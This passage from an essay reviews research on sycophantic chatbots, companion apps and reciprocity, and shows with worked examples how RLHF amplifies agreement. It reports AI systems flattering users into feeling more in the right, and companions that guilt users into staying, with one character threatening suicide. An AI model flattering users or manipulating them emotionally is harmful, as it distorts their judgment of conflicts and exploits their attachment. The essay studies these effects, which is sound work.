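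People who received affirmation rated themselves as more in the right on a seven-point scale, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined disputes and by 0.49 points in the real ones. The effects were smaller in the real disputes, perhaps because people knew more about them than the chatbot did. The reported percentages imply that, in the real disputes, people the chatbot had affirmed still rated their willingness to make amends at about 4.4 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint.

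In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Among those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. These messages were the closest the experiments came to measuring behaviour, but the recipient was fictional. The researchers did not follow up with the people who had real conflicts to see whether any apologised.

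It is also unclear how much of the difference came from affirmation. In the live chats, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Because there was no neutral chatbot, the affirming one may have made people surer of themselves, the disapproving one may have made them doubt themselves, or both. The affirming chatbot was realistic, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users at similar rates when the researchers gave them the same conversations, but companies don't sell chatbots that find every user at fault.

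It is also hard to say which group judged their conflicts better. In the imagined disputes, the disapproving reply at least matched the verdict of Reddit's readers. For the live chats, the researchers sought ambiguous conflicts in which either side might have a reasonable case. Some of those users had probably done nothing wrong, and a chatbot that persuaded them to apologise anyway gave them bad advice. In the quarrel over the hospital appointments, an assistant instructed to condemn the user would do so even if the sister had broken a promise to drive.

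In a later experiment, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a team that again included Cheng and Lee, had 1,099 people discuss conflicts with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but the two results together suggest that much of the difference in the earlier experiments came from the chatbot that objected. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as quiet agreement, so an assistant that merely stops praising users may do little to make them reconsider a quarrel.

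Two simpler remedies failed in the imagined disputes. Replies in a flat, machine-like style influenced people's judgments as much as warm ones. People trusted a reply less and rated it lower when told that an AI, rather than a human, had written it, but the reply changed their views of the dispute just as much. The second result is a further reason to doubt that a notice saying "this is not a human" protects anyone from bad advice, whatever its effect on attachment.

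### What do three weeks of agreement change?

Ibrahim and colleagues ran five preregistered studies with a total of 3,075 people, mainly to learn how affirmation affects users' other relationships. They compared a sycophantic assistant, which supported the user's views, with a neutral one, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. The last two studies added a challenging assistant that questioned users' views and offered counterarguments. All three assistants ran on the same version of GPT-4o.

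In the first study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated the kinds of support they would want, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They wanted understanding and reassurance about their strengths much more from a person, but wanted practical information from either about equally. In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the assistants. They rated the sycophantic one higher for understanding and reassurance, but no higher for information. So people appreciate emotional support from an assistant, even though they may not go to one for it.

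In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally confide in, then discussed their problem with an assistant. Those who used a sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make the person they had named understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. This partly supports Zohar and colleagues' hypothesis that a comforting chatbot gives people less reason to seek out others. But the study did not measure whether participants later contacted that person.

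The fourth study followed 1,364 people, representative of US adults in age, gender and ethnicity, for three weeks. One group had no assistant. Everyone else had 12 conversations with an assistant, choosing from 16 topics that involved doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The table compares the sycophantic assistant with the neutral one. The effect size, d, is the difference in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small.

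| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral | d |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the assistant as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | −0.08 |
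| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference | 0.06 |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | No significant difference (p = 0.08) | 0.11 |

The gap in social satisfaction is real but small. A randomly chosen user of the neutral assistant would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the other assistant about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistants made no difference. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure. The two groups differed on only one of the study's four main outcomes, their preference for advice from an assistant or from people.

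Ibrahim and colleagues think that sycophantic assistants make people less satisfied with their friends by comparison. People with the neutral assistant felt more understood by the humans in their lives than by the assistant, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic assistant, the difference was only 0.13 points, and people with a smaller difference tended to be less satisfied with their social lives. But the data also fit the reverse explanation, that people who are already unhappy with their friends come to feel better understood by a chatbot. Randomly assigning people to assistants doesn't rule this out, because the researchers couldn't also randomly assign how understood people felt.

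The result also doesn't show that people would have been better off without an assistant. It compares two assistants, and the neutral one may have made its users more content with their friends by presenting other people's points of view. The group without an assistant completed only the first and last surveys, so it helps little in tracking satisfaction from week to week.

The most reassuring result for anyone worried that chatbots replace people is that time spent with others did not change. But participants reported that time themselves, and a person can spend just as many evenings with a sister while no longer telling her anything important. Three weeks is also short. Lower satisfaction might eventually lead people to withdraw, or it might disappear as the novelty of the assistant wears off.

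Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use assistants. That is true if the effects last and ordinary use resembles the experiment. But the researchers paid people to have a dozen conversations about questionable decisions, and someone who mostly asks ChatGPT about recipes gets much less affirmation. On the other hand, the assistants in the study kept no memory between conversations, while commercial assistants increasingly remember their users, which could make them seem more understanding. The effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social networks or more agreeable personalities, so a company could not avoid them just by protecting its loneliest users.

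### Is pushback better than merely withholding affirmation?

After each conversation, people who had used the challenging or neutral assistant felt less understood than people who had used the sycophantic one, found the conversation less helpful, felt less good and were less inclined to act on the advice. People who had used the challenging assistant were also less certain of their views than those who had used the sycophantic one, but people who had used the neutral assistant did not differ significantly in certainty from those who had used the sycophantic one.

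So pushback may do something that neutrality doesn't. This fits with Cheng and colleagues finding large effects with a chatbot that objected, and Ibrahim and colleagues finding no rise in blame when they compared affirmation with neutrality. The evidence is still weak, because the planned comparisons tested each alternative against the sycophantic assistant, not challenge against neutrality. Being less certain is also an improvement only for people who were too certain. Many participants probably were, since the conversations were about doubtful decisions, but the researchers did not check whether anyone decided better.

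The main results on social satisfaction and advice-seeking compare the sycophantic assistant with the neutral one, so they show the effect of removing affirmation, not of adding objections. An assistant that argues might make friends seem kinder by comparison, but it might also make people dread another argument when they get home. Users of the sycophantic assistant felt better right after each conversation, but their general emotional wellbeing was no better or worse than that of people using either alternative.

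### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

In the fifth study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three assistants, unlabeled and in random order, and choose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, well above the third expected by chance. They said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to call their choice the most objective.

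This is only modest evidence that everyone wants flattery. People chose after just three exchanges with each assistant, and more than 45% picked something else. First impressions may favour the most pleasant assistant, and people might choose differently after living with its advice for a year. But in the three-week study, people with the sycophantic assistant felt increasingly understood as the weeks went on, so there is little sign that they tire of affirmation.

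Cheng and colleagues found a similar preference. Their participants rated affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, and said they were 13% more likely to return to the affirming chatbot with similar questions. They also trusted it more, both to be competent and to be honest and well-meaning. These differences are almost surprisingly small, given that the other chatbot told participants they had behaved badly. Training an assistant on such ratings will still push it towards agreement.

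People often don't recognise flattery, so they don't discount it. Cheng and colleagues' participants described the affirming chatbot as objective or unbiased in 7% of their written comments, about as often as the disapproving one (8%). In three experiments described by PsyPost, people who discussed political topics such as gun control and abortion with chatbots saw the sycophantic ones as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as biased. The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average, an effect Ibrahim and colleagues did not find after three weeks of personal advice. The results may differ because people feel more flattered when a chatbot agrees with their politics than when it agrees with a personal decision, such as skipping a wedding.

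The preference for agreement is a problem for letting users choose how much friction they get. If a company offered the three styles as settings, many users would pick the one that made human company slightly less satisfying, and they wouldn't be able to tell from experience that it had this effect. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such settings are unlikely to be enough and that companies will mainly have to change the models. They also suggest telling people about the effects before they choose, but did not test this.

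### When does comfort help?

Michael Inzlicht and Paul Bloom, who later co-wrote *Against frictionless AI*, helped write the best-known defence of comfort from AI, "In praise of empathic AI" (2024). It argues that AI can express empathy without some of the biases that limit human empathy, and that this could improve people's lives even if the AI feels nothing. People often run short of sympathy, as a nurse might at the end of a double shift, and they tend to sympathise more readily with those who resemble them. The essay acknowledges serious risks, but its case is strong for people who would otherwise get no sympathy.

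Comfort can also make people more open to another point of view. In Li and Shih's *Managing Anger* (2026), a preregistered experiment, 1,208 people recalled something at work that had made them angry and discussed it with a partner they believed to be either an AI or a human. The partner helped them find a different way to understand the event, and some partners also validated their feelings. Help is usually less effective when people know it comes from an AI, and human empathy worked best in this experiment. But according to UCLA Anderson Review, people reported less anger after talking to a chatbot that acknowledged their emotions than after talking to one that did not.

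The chatbot in that experiment acknowledged people's anger and then offered another way to see what had happened, without needing to condemn their boss. An assistant could combine validation and pushback in the same way when responding to the quarrel over the hospital appointments. It could tell the user that weeks of driving would exhaust anyone, then ask what the sister's month had been like.

The three-week study can't separate the effects of sympathy from those of agreement. To make their neutral assistant, Ibrahim and colleagues had a second model strip validating and affirming language from its replies, which probably removed some harmless sympathy along with the agreement. If so, users may have liked the sycophantic assistant partly for its kindness and been harmed partly by its agreement, or the other way round. A better test would compare an assistant that sympathises and agrees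 with one that sympathises just as warmly but disagrees when the facts warrant it.

The evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness is mixed. Fortune (2026) reports that loneliness fell among nearly 1,000 older adults who talked to a chatbot in a New York pilot programme. This is encouraging, particularly for people who live alone, but it doesn't show that the chatbot caused the fall. People often join such programmes at a low point and would feel somewhat better a few months later anyway. Contact with the staff who set up the device may also help.

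*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships, but people who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more. With 183 people, the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in Ibrahim and colleagues' study.

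OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a larger trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Average loneliness started slightly above the general population's level and fell to around that level. People socialised slightly less by the end, but on average they did not reach the level that signals a risk of isolation. Emotional dependence remained low, at about 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

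That trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that ChatGPT caused either change. Its better-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. Critics of companion apps often cite this correlation as evidence of harm. But participants chose how long to chat beyond the required minimum, and lonely people have more reason to keep going. Heavy use may cause loneliness, result from it, or both. To find out, researchers would have to vary how much people use the chatbot, for example by capping use for a randomly chosen half of them.

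How long a study lasts may also affect what it finds. Lila Metko, in a summary for the newsletter BrainPost, describes research suggesting that AI is good at lifting people's mood immediately but that human relationships do more to reduce loneliness over time. Most studies of AI companions can't pick up such a difference because, according to RC Trust, a German research centre, they capture a single moment. A recent review by Yulu Pi and Rosco Hunter covered just 17 studies that followed people over time. An immediate lift may be all someone wants from a chatbot when they can't sleep after a row with their sister, but a person who has been lonely for a year needs help that lasts. A higher mood rating after each conversation is poor evidence that they are getting it.

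## What does reciprocity do, and should an assistant ask for it?

People who rely on a friend through a bad year usually give something back, perhaps by listening to the friend's troubles or looking after the cat. An assistant will listen for as long as the user likes, and the user owes nothing in return except sometimes a monthly fee. A designer who thinks users lose something this way could have the assistant ask for patience, courtesy or attention. Whether this would help them depends on why giving back is good for people, and on whether it is still good for them when nobody receives anything.

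### Favours, debts and confidences

In *The Norm of Reciprocity*, the sociologist Alvin Gouldner (1960) hypothesised that moral codes everywhere contain a rule that people should help, and not injure, those who have helped them. He thought the rule makes cooperation easier to start, because whoever goes first can expect repayment. It also holds people together afterwards, since it feels wrong to walk away from someone you still owe. Gouldner allowed that the rule can't apply with full force to children, old people or people with disabilities, who may be unable to repay. He later argued that societies also need people who give something for nothing.

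In 1971 the psychologist Dennis Regan showed how easily someone can exploit the rule of reciprocity. Each student in his experiment worked alongside a man who was secretly helping the experimenter. In some sessions the man went out during a break and came back with a Coca-Cola for the student. Later he asked the student to buy raffle tickets. Students given the drink bought about twice as many tickets as those given nothing. How much they liked him made little difference, so they seem to have bought the tickets because they felt they owed him. The same rule that sustains friendships therefore lets a stranger give someone an unrequested gift and get back more than it was worth.

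People treat reciprocity differently in different relationships. Margaret Clark and Judson Mills distinguished exchange relationships, in which people give a benefit in return for another, from communal relationships, in which they give because the other person needs it. In an experiment they published in 1979, unmarried men helped a woman with a task. Those who had heard that she was married liked her more if she repaid the help straight away. Others had heard that she was single and new to the area, so they could hope for a closer relationship, and they liked her less if she repaid them. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) reports a similar contrast from later research. At work, people considered how useful someone might be to them before returning a favour. In private life they were, if anything, keener to repay people who were unlikely to do much for them in future.

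A ChatGPT subscription is an exchange in which the user pays, gets answers and owes nothing more. Companies also charge for companion apps, but sell them as communal relationships. In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) found both attitudes in one testimonial on the website of the companion app Replika, where a customer says he loves his Replika "like she was human" and calls it the best chatbot money can buy.

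People also trade confidences. In *Taking Turns* (2013), Susan Sprecher and colleagues had pairs of strangers get to know each other. In some pairs, the two people took turns asking and answering personal questions. In others, one person asked all the questions first, and then they swapped roles. The people who took turns liked each other more, both before the other pairs swapped and afterward, when everyone had asked and answered. Apparently it mattered that neither person had to open up alone, as well as how much they learned about each other.

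Giving help may also be good for the giver. In *Providing Social Support May Be More Beneficial Than Receiving It* (2003), Stephanie Brown and colleagues followed 423 older married couples for five years. People who gave practical help to friends, relatives and neighbours, or emotional support to their spouse, were less likely to die. Receiving support made no difference to the risk of death once the researchers took giving into account. They adjusted for people's health at the start, but healthier people find it easier to help others, and the adjustment may not fully account for this. The result also comes from older married people and may not hold for someone exhausted by caring full-time for a parent with dementia.

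The study doesn't settle why giving might help. If feeling needed is enough, helping a chatbot that convincingly imitates a needy friend might work as well as helping a real one. But if the benefit comes from the relationships people build by helping each other, helping a chatbot wouldn't provide it.

### Effort as a sign of care

Help is also evidence of how much somebody cares. A friend who answers the phone at two in the morning has given up sleep, and the caller knows it. In 2023 the psychologist Anat Perry used this idea to argue against AI empathy. According to *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (Tagesson and Stenseke, 2024), she holds that people value human empathy because it is demanding and finite, so receiving it shows that they matter to the giver. An AI system can produce kind words for everybody without emotional effort, so its kindness doesn't show this. Perry (2026), in *The Predictive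 Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, adds that people treat empathy as a sign of how someone will behave towards them later. She reports experiments in which the effort people thought a human had made strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) tested whether people choose to receive empathy from a human or an AI. In three studies, participants imagined events such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a reply from one of two decks, accurately labelled "HUMAN" and "AI". In a fourth study, people described events from their own lives and later received replies written for them by the sources they had picked.

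| Study | People | Who wrote the human replies | Chose a human | AI's lead in ratings of the reply (seven-point scale) | AI's lead in perceived effort (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 196 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 195 | Crisis responders and other people whose replies had rated highly | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
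| 4 | 148 | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.23 |

People slightly preferred human replies, but about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose the AI most of the time. Those who received AI replies rated them as more empathetic. The AI's lead was much smaller when the human replies came from people who were good at writing them.

The results on effort only partly support Perry. People felt more heard when they thought more effort had gone into a reply, but they thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. Wenger and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered as if the AI were a person, or may really have seen effort in its replies without considering that empathy takes an AI system no effort. The humans were also strangers who wrote because it was their task, so their replies were weak evidence of care. Perry's argument is more plausible for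 friends, whose clumsy text messages may mean more than polished ones from ChatGPT, but these studies didn't include friends.

Tagesson and Stenseke object that empathy needn't be scarce to be valuable. They cite research in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathetic and more willing to hug a member of another group. They argue that the people who were hugged surely wouldn't think the hugs less genuine. But a hug still takes time and perhaps some courage, so the example doesn't show that people would value care that takes no effort. Tagesson and Stenseke also imagine an AI system tuned to treat one person as more important than anyone else. Its concern might well feel authentic, but a company could supply the same devotion to every customer, so the devotion wouldn't be evidence that any one of them was special. Adding a pause before a sympathetic reply, to suggest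 that the assistant had to search for the words, would be misleading for the same reason.

### Returning favours to a machine

People follow some of these rules with computers. In an experiment that B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass published in 1997, a computer helped people search for information. Then either the same computer or a different one asked them for help with a dull job, comparing colours to build a palette suited to human eyes. People did more comparisons when the same computer asked.

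Youngme Moon found in 2000 that people also gave a computer more intimate answers when it first disclosed something about itself than when it simply asked questions. Before asking about a person's biggest disappointment in life, for example, the computer displayed a message saying that most users never needed its full speed, so it rarely reached its potential. This message described only the machine's hardware and didn't explicitly claim that it had feelings.

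Those experiments used computers of the 1990s, and the machines' novelty may have contributed to the results. Evelien Heyselaar repeated one of the classic experiments for a 2023 paper and did not find the original effect. She suggested that people respond socially to a technology mainly while it is new. But the exchange of confidences has reappeared with chatbots. In *"I Hear You, I Feel You"* (2020), Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues had 47 people talk to a chatbot for three weeks. People who used a version that disclosed a lot about itself revealed deeper feelings when answering sensitive questions. The chatbot had no life to disclose, so its designers had invented what it said about itself.

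Knowing that an AI companion is artificial does not always prevent users from feeling guilt, obligation or grief. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) found this in an analysis of 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. The researchers think companions seem to reciprocate because their replies fit what the user has just written, they refer to earlier conversations and they have a recognisable personality. The researchers had searched for posts with words suggesting attachment, distress or overuse, so the sample shows that some people feel obliged to chatbots, but not how many.

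### Companion apps that appeal for care

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) of the University of Washington interviewed 16 people about romantic relationships they had with AI when they were 18 to 25. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. Ten had used companion apps, and six had used general assistants such as ChatGPT.

Several of the chatbots claimed to need looking after. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved it or was only there because it met a need. She swore she did, but the questions continued. A man told ChatGPT he was tired of studying and politely asked how it was. It replied that his tiredness made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked what was worrying it, and the conversation turned from his exhaustion to the chatbot's supposed fears.

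In the most extreme case, a woman tried to break up with a character on Character.AI and it threatened suicide. She said this scared her a lot, although she knew the character wasn't a real person. A user had created the character and based it on someone in a book who had a mental illness.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to their users, but sixteen interviews and some selected screenshots can't establish what the companies intended. A model playing a desperate lover may threaten suicide because desperate lovers do so in fiction, not because anyone at the company wanted it to. But a company can profit from the drama even if it didn't plan it. One participant's AI boyfriend would block her when they argued, and she used up her free messages trying to win it back, so she had to pay for more.

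Chen and Hiniker (2026) report in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* that participants in the same study also credited the relationships with improving their wellbeing and teaching them social skills. Participants also said that they had become less interested in romantic relationships with people.

In a larger study, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six companion apps and say it was leaving after four exchanges. They call these "real farewells" in the abstract, but no human users took part. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. About a fifth of these replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Others complained that it was too soon to go or hinted at something the user would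 miss. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support wellbeing, produced no such replies in 200 goodbyes, so a company can evidently offer a friendly chatbot without using these tactics.

The researchers then had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and choose a farewell message. People who got a plain goodbye in reply stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those who got "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" stayed for 42 seconds. The most effective reply, which mentioned one more thing the companion wanted to say, kept people for 98 seconds.

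Curiosity helped to explain the longest stays, and anger explained some of the extra messages, but guilt did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that politeness played a part. Overall, 43% of the people replied politely, as did 54% of those whose companion had said it needed them. One participant kept reassuring the companion after clearly saying they wanted to leave. When a reply described the companion grabbing the user by the arm, one person offered to come back after eight that evening.

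Guilt might matter more after a year with a companion than after 15 minutes. The experiment may also overstate the effect of manipulation, because a plain goodbye gives people nothing to answer, while almost any question or unfinished remark would have kept some of them typing. Needy messages also harm companies. In a later experiment, needy or coercive language had the strongest effect in making people feel manipulated, want to stop using the app and speak badly of it.

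### Can anyone be a friend to a chatbot?

Lott and Hasselberger argue that nobody who understands what existing chatbots are can care about one as a friend would. This challenges a possible defence of reciprocity, that a companion which asked for better things than these apps do would let people practise caring for someone. A friend cares about another's good for that other's sake. This makes sense only if the other has a good of its own, meaning needs and interests that don't depend on anyone else's purposes. Food and health are good for a camel whether or not people want to ride it, but clean oil is "good" for a car only because it keeps the car doing what people built it to do. Lott and Hasselberger think chatbots are like cars in having no good of their own.

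Most philosophers who write about AI friendship ask whether the machine can care about the user. Helton (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, asks whether the user can care for the machine. A woman may be passionately attached to her chatbot and want to look after it, but Helton argues that being disposed to give care depends partly on whether the other party can receive it, and the chatbot can't. This argument would still apply to a user who doesn't mind that the chatbot doesn't care about them.

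Lott and Hasselberger answer the objection that users love the character and not the software by imagining Lamentbot, a program that plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise. If a virus made the character cheerful, the program would be broken, because the character's happiness or misery matters only insofar as it serves the people who use it. The same applies to a companion designed to sound lonely when the user is away. Its loneliness is a product feature, so a user who spends an evening soothing it has not comforted anyone.

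Other writers defend one-sided relationships. The roboticist Kate Darling compares robots to pets, though Lott and Hasselberger reply that a dog, unlike a robot, has a good of its own. The Prindle Institute points out that people also get satisfaction from attachments to celebrities, digital pets and imaginary friends. That seems right, and Lott and Hasselberger accept that companions may benefit some people. Their argument shows that the relationship is not friendship, but it may still be worth having.

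The weakest step is the claim that chatbots have no good of their own, which Helton says she is presuming. Dogs have a good of their own even though people breed them for particular jobs, so being made for a purpose doesn't rule it out. Lott and Hasselberger would answer that dogs are living organisms, but that alone wouldn't persuade someone who thinks a machine could have experiences without being alive. If an AI system's life could go well or badly for it, asking for consideration would no longer be a pretence.

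Helton (2026), in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, also argues that trying to be friends with a chatbot is bad in itself, even when it has good effects. The user is exercising one of the most valuable human capacities on something that can't respond to it, much as if somebody kept blocking their way down the street. Helton accepts that relief from loneliness may outweigh this. A reader commented that someone who ties their own legs together on purpose isn't wronged, and neither is someone who knows what a chatbot is and talks to it for comfort. The reader has a point about users who have made that choice, but the objection is less convincing for users whose companions insist that they are real, as many did in Chen and Hiniker's study.

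Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, objects on grounds that don't depend on what an AI system is. The company that runs a companion controls one side of the relationship from outside it. In February 2023 Replika's owner removed sexual roleplay, and users found that companions they had known for months or years had become cold and distant. The user makes a commitment, but nobody inside the relationship has a matching obligation. This counts against having a companion ask for loyalty or care. Unlike a friend, a companion can't promise loyalty in return, because the company could change its personality at any time.

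### What could an assistant honestly ask for?

Courtesy is the mildest thing an assistant could request. People who give a machine orders all day without needing to be polite might get out of the habit of saying "please" to anyone. In 2018 Amazon and Google introduced features that had their voice assistants praise children for asking politely. Such praise rewards good manners without pretending that rudeness hurts the machine.

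It is unclear how far such habits carry over. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (2021), Hiniker and other colleagues taught 22 children aged 5 to 10 to say a nonsense word, "bungo", to make a talking agent speed up. When a parent later spoke slowly, most of the children tried the word on the parent, often playfully. Few tried it on a researcher they barely knew. So children can carry a phrase from a machine to a person, but they also notice who they are talking to. The polite farewells in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment suggest that adults stay polite enough without an assistant demanding it.

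Asking for courtesy could also deepen attachment. A companion that thanks people for their patience and forgives them for snapping may seem more like a person who can be let down. Nobody appears to have compared an assistant that asks for courtesy with one that doesn't, measuring both how users treat other people and how attached they become. For now, the evidence is stronger for an effect on attachment than for an effect on how users treat others. People disclosed more to chatbots that seemed to confide in them, and some of Chen and Hiniker's participants took it upon themselves to reassure a machine.

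An honest request would still make sense if the user knew exactly who benefited from it. "I need you" fails this test. In the quarrel over the hospital appointments, asking how the family had divided the driving before would pass, because the user gets a better answer in return for the effort. An assistant can also ask for patience while it checks whether two medicines are safe together, if it is really checking. If a company wants ratings, the assistant can say that the company uses them to improve its product, without suggesting that a bad rating would hurt the assistant's feelings.

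It is harder to say whether the assistant should ask the user to come back and report how the next conversation with the sister went. The request could encourage the user to have that conversation. But ChatGPT made a similar request of one of Chen and Hiniker's participants when he left for school, telling him to enjoy his day and saying it wanted to hear that night how everything had gone. Chen and Hiniker count this as coaxing, and a company that measures success by return visits has an obvious interest in it. The assistant could offer to help again if the talk went badly, which leaves the decision with the user and doesn't claim that anybody is waiting for news.

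Chen and Hiniker recommend that designers of AI companions "design for reciprocity", meaning that a companion should match the level of intimacy a user shows instead of always raising it. A companion can do that without asking the user for anything.

An assistant could also direct the user's generosity to people who can receive it. It might suggest offering to take the sister's next turn at the hospital, or ringing the friend who listened to all this last month to ask how they are. If giving protects the giver's health, as Brown and colleagues' results suggest, giving to these people would also help someone else. This also fits Zohar and colleagues' view that lonely people should turn back to their relationships. Users might be somewhat reluctant, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who had talked to a flattering assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make a confidant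 understand them.

The suggestion would be a mistake for some users. Someone who has nursed a dying parent all week needs rest, and telling them to do more for others would be cruel. Gouldner's exceptions also apply, because people who are very ill or frail may have little to give back and may already feel like a burden. A patient who has asked every friend for a lift to chemotherapy may be glad to be able to ask Claude about the side effects at midnight without owing anyone another favour.

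## Why does training for helpfulness work against friction?

Much of the friction described so far is something an assistant writes, such as an objection, a hint in place of an answer, or a request that the user try first. How often it writes these depends heavily on its training. RLHF, a standard way of making an assistant helpful, makes it more likely to write replies that people like when they read them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how a slight preference for agreement among the people who rate replies can make an assistant noticeably more agreeable. The same algebra applies to any kind of reply that raters like slightly more or less than the alternative.

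### From choices to scores

Developers first turn people's choices into numbers. They usually do this with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every reply has a score, r, and that the chance of someone preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two replies have equal scores, people pick each one half the time. If reply A leads by 0.2, they pick it 55% of the time, and if it leads by 2, they pick it 88% of the time. Developers fit the reward model so that its scores match the choices in the preference data as closely as possible. A choice counts the same in the formula whether people picked the reply for being right or for being pleasant.

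### From scores to behaviour

The developer then adjusts the assistant to earn high scores without moving too far from the model it started as, called the base model. Formally, the developer looks for the reply probabilities π that maximise

average score − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ stands for the base model's probabilities. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from them and is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how hard the training pushes, because a larger β makes moving away from the base model cheaper. The solution is

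π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

The formula multiplies the base model's probability of writing reply y by a weight that grows exponentially with the reply's score. It then divides by Z, the total of these products over all possible replies, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In an example with made-up numbers, a user says that their sister never drives their father to hospital, having mentioned earlier that the sister did all the driving last spring. The base model agrees with the false claim 40% of the time and corrects it 60% of the time. Agreeing replies score 1.0, corrections score 0.8, and β is 2. The weighted total is 0.4 × e^2.0, or about 2.96, for agreement and 0.6 × e^1.6, or about 2.97, for correction, so the trained assistant agrees about 50% of the time. Agreement has risen by about ten percentage points, although raters preferred it in only 55% of comparisons. If β were 10,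 the assistant would agree 83% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general result about such changes:

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

A is 1 if a reply agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and the covariance is taken over the replies the base model would write. The covariance equals the share of replies that agree, times the share that don't, times the difference between their average weights. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when the agreeing replies have a larger average weight than the others. In the illustration, dividing the covariance by the overall average weight, 5.93, gives 0.4 × 0.6 × (7.39 − 4.95) / 5.93, the same ten-point rise.

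The formula also shows that training does the most damage where the base model could go either way, which is probably common in family quarrels and rare in questions about capital cities. A base model that accepted the false claim only 1% of the time would accept it 1.5% of the time after training, because the product of the two shares is so small. Since weights grow exponentially with score, the highest-scoring replies matter most when training pushes hard. A few brilliantly written replies, whether flattering or corrective, can then outweigh a better average score for the other kind.

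The same calculation applies to friction. Suppose a student asks for the solution to an equation, and the base model asks the student to try first in 20% of its replies and gives a full solution in the other 80%. Asking the student to try first scores 0.5, a full solution scores 1.0, and β is again 2. The weighted totals are 0.2 × e^1.0, or about 0.54, and 0.8 × e^2.0, or about 5.91, so requests to try first fall from 20% of replies to about 8%. With a β of 10, they would fall to less than 0.2%. The real scores may be closer together or further apart, although people did rate challenging assistants as less helpful in the experiments on affirmation.

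Friction is also harder to train in when the base model rarely produces it. If the base model asked students to try first only 1% of the time, training at the same strength would raise that to 20% only if raters preferred this reply to the full solution in 83% of comparisons. So a developer who wants an assistant to ask for effort may need to train it on examples of this before collecting ratings.

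### Do reward models favour agreement?

In this theory, training amplifies a bias already in people's choices. To measure the bias, Shapira and colleagues convert the agreeing reply's chance of winning each comparison with a correcting reply into log-odds, then average across comparisons. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the choices and training is light, agreement rises when this average is positive. The average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies have a 60% chance of beating a correction, and the tenth, which endorses something plainly dangerous, has a 1% chance. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so light training would reduce agreement.

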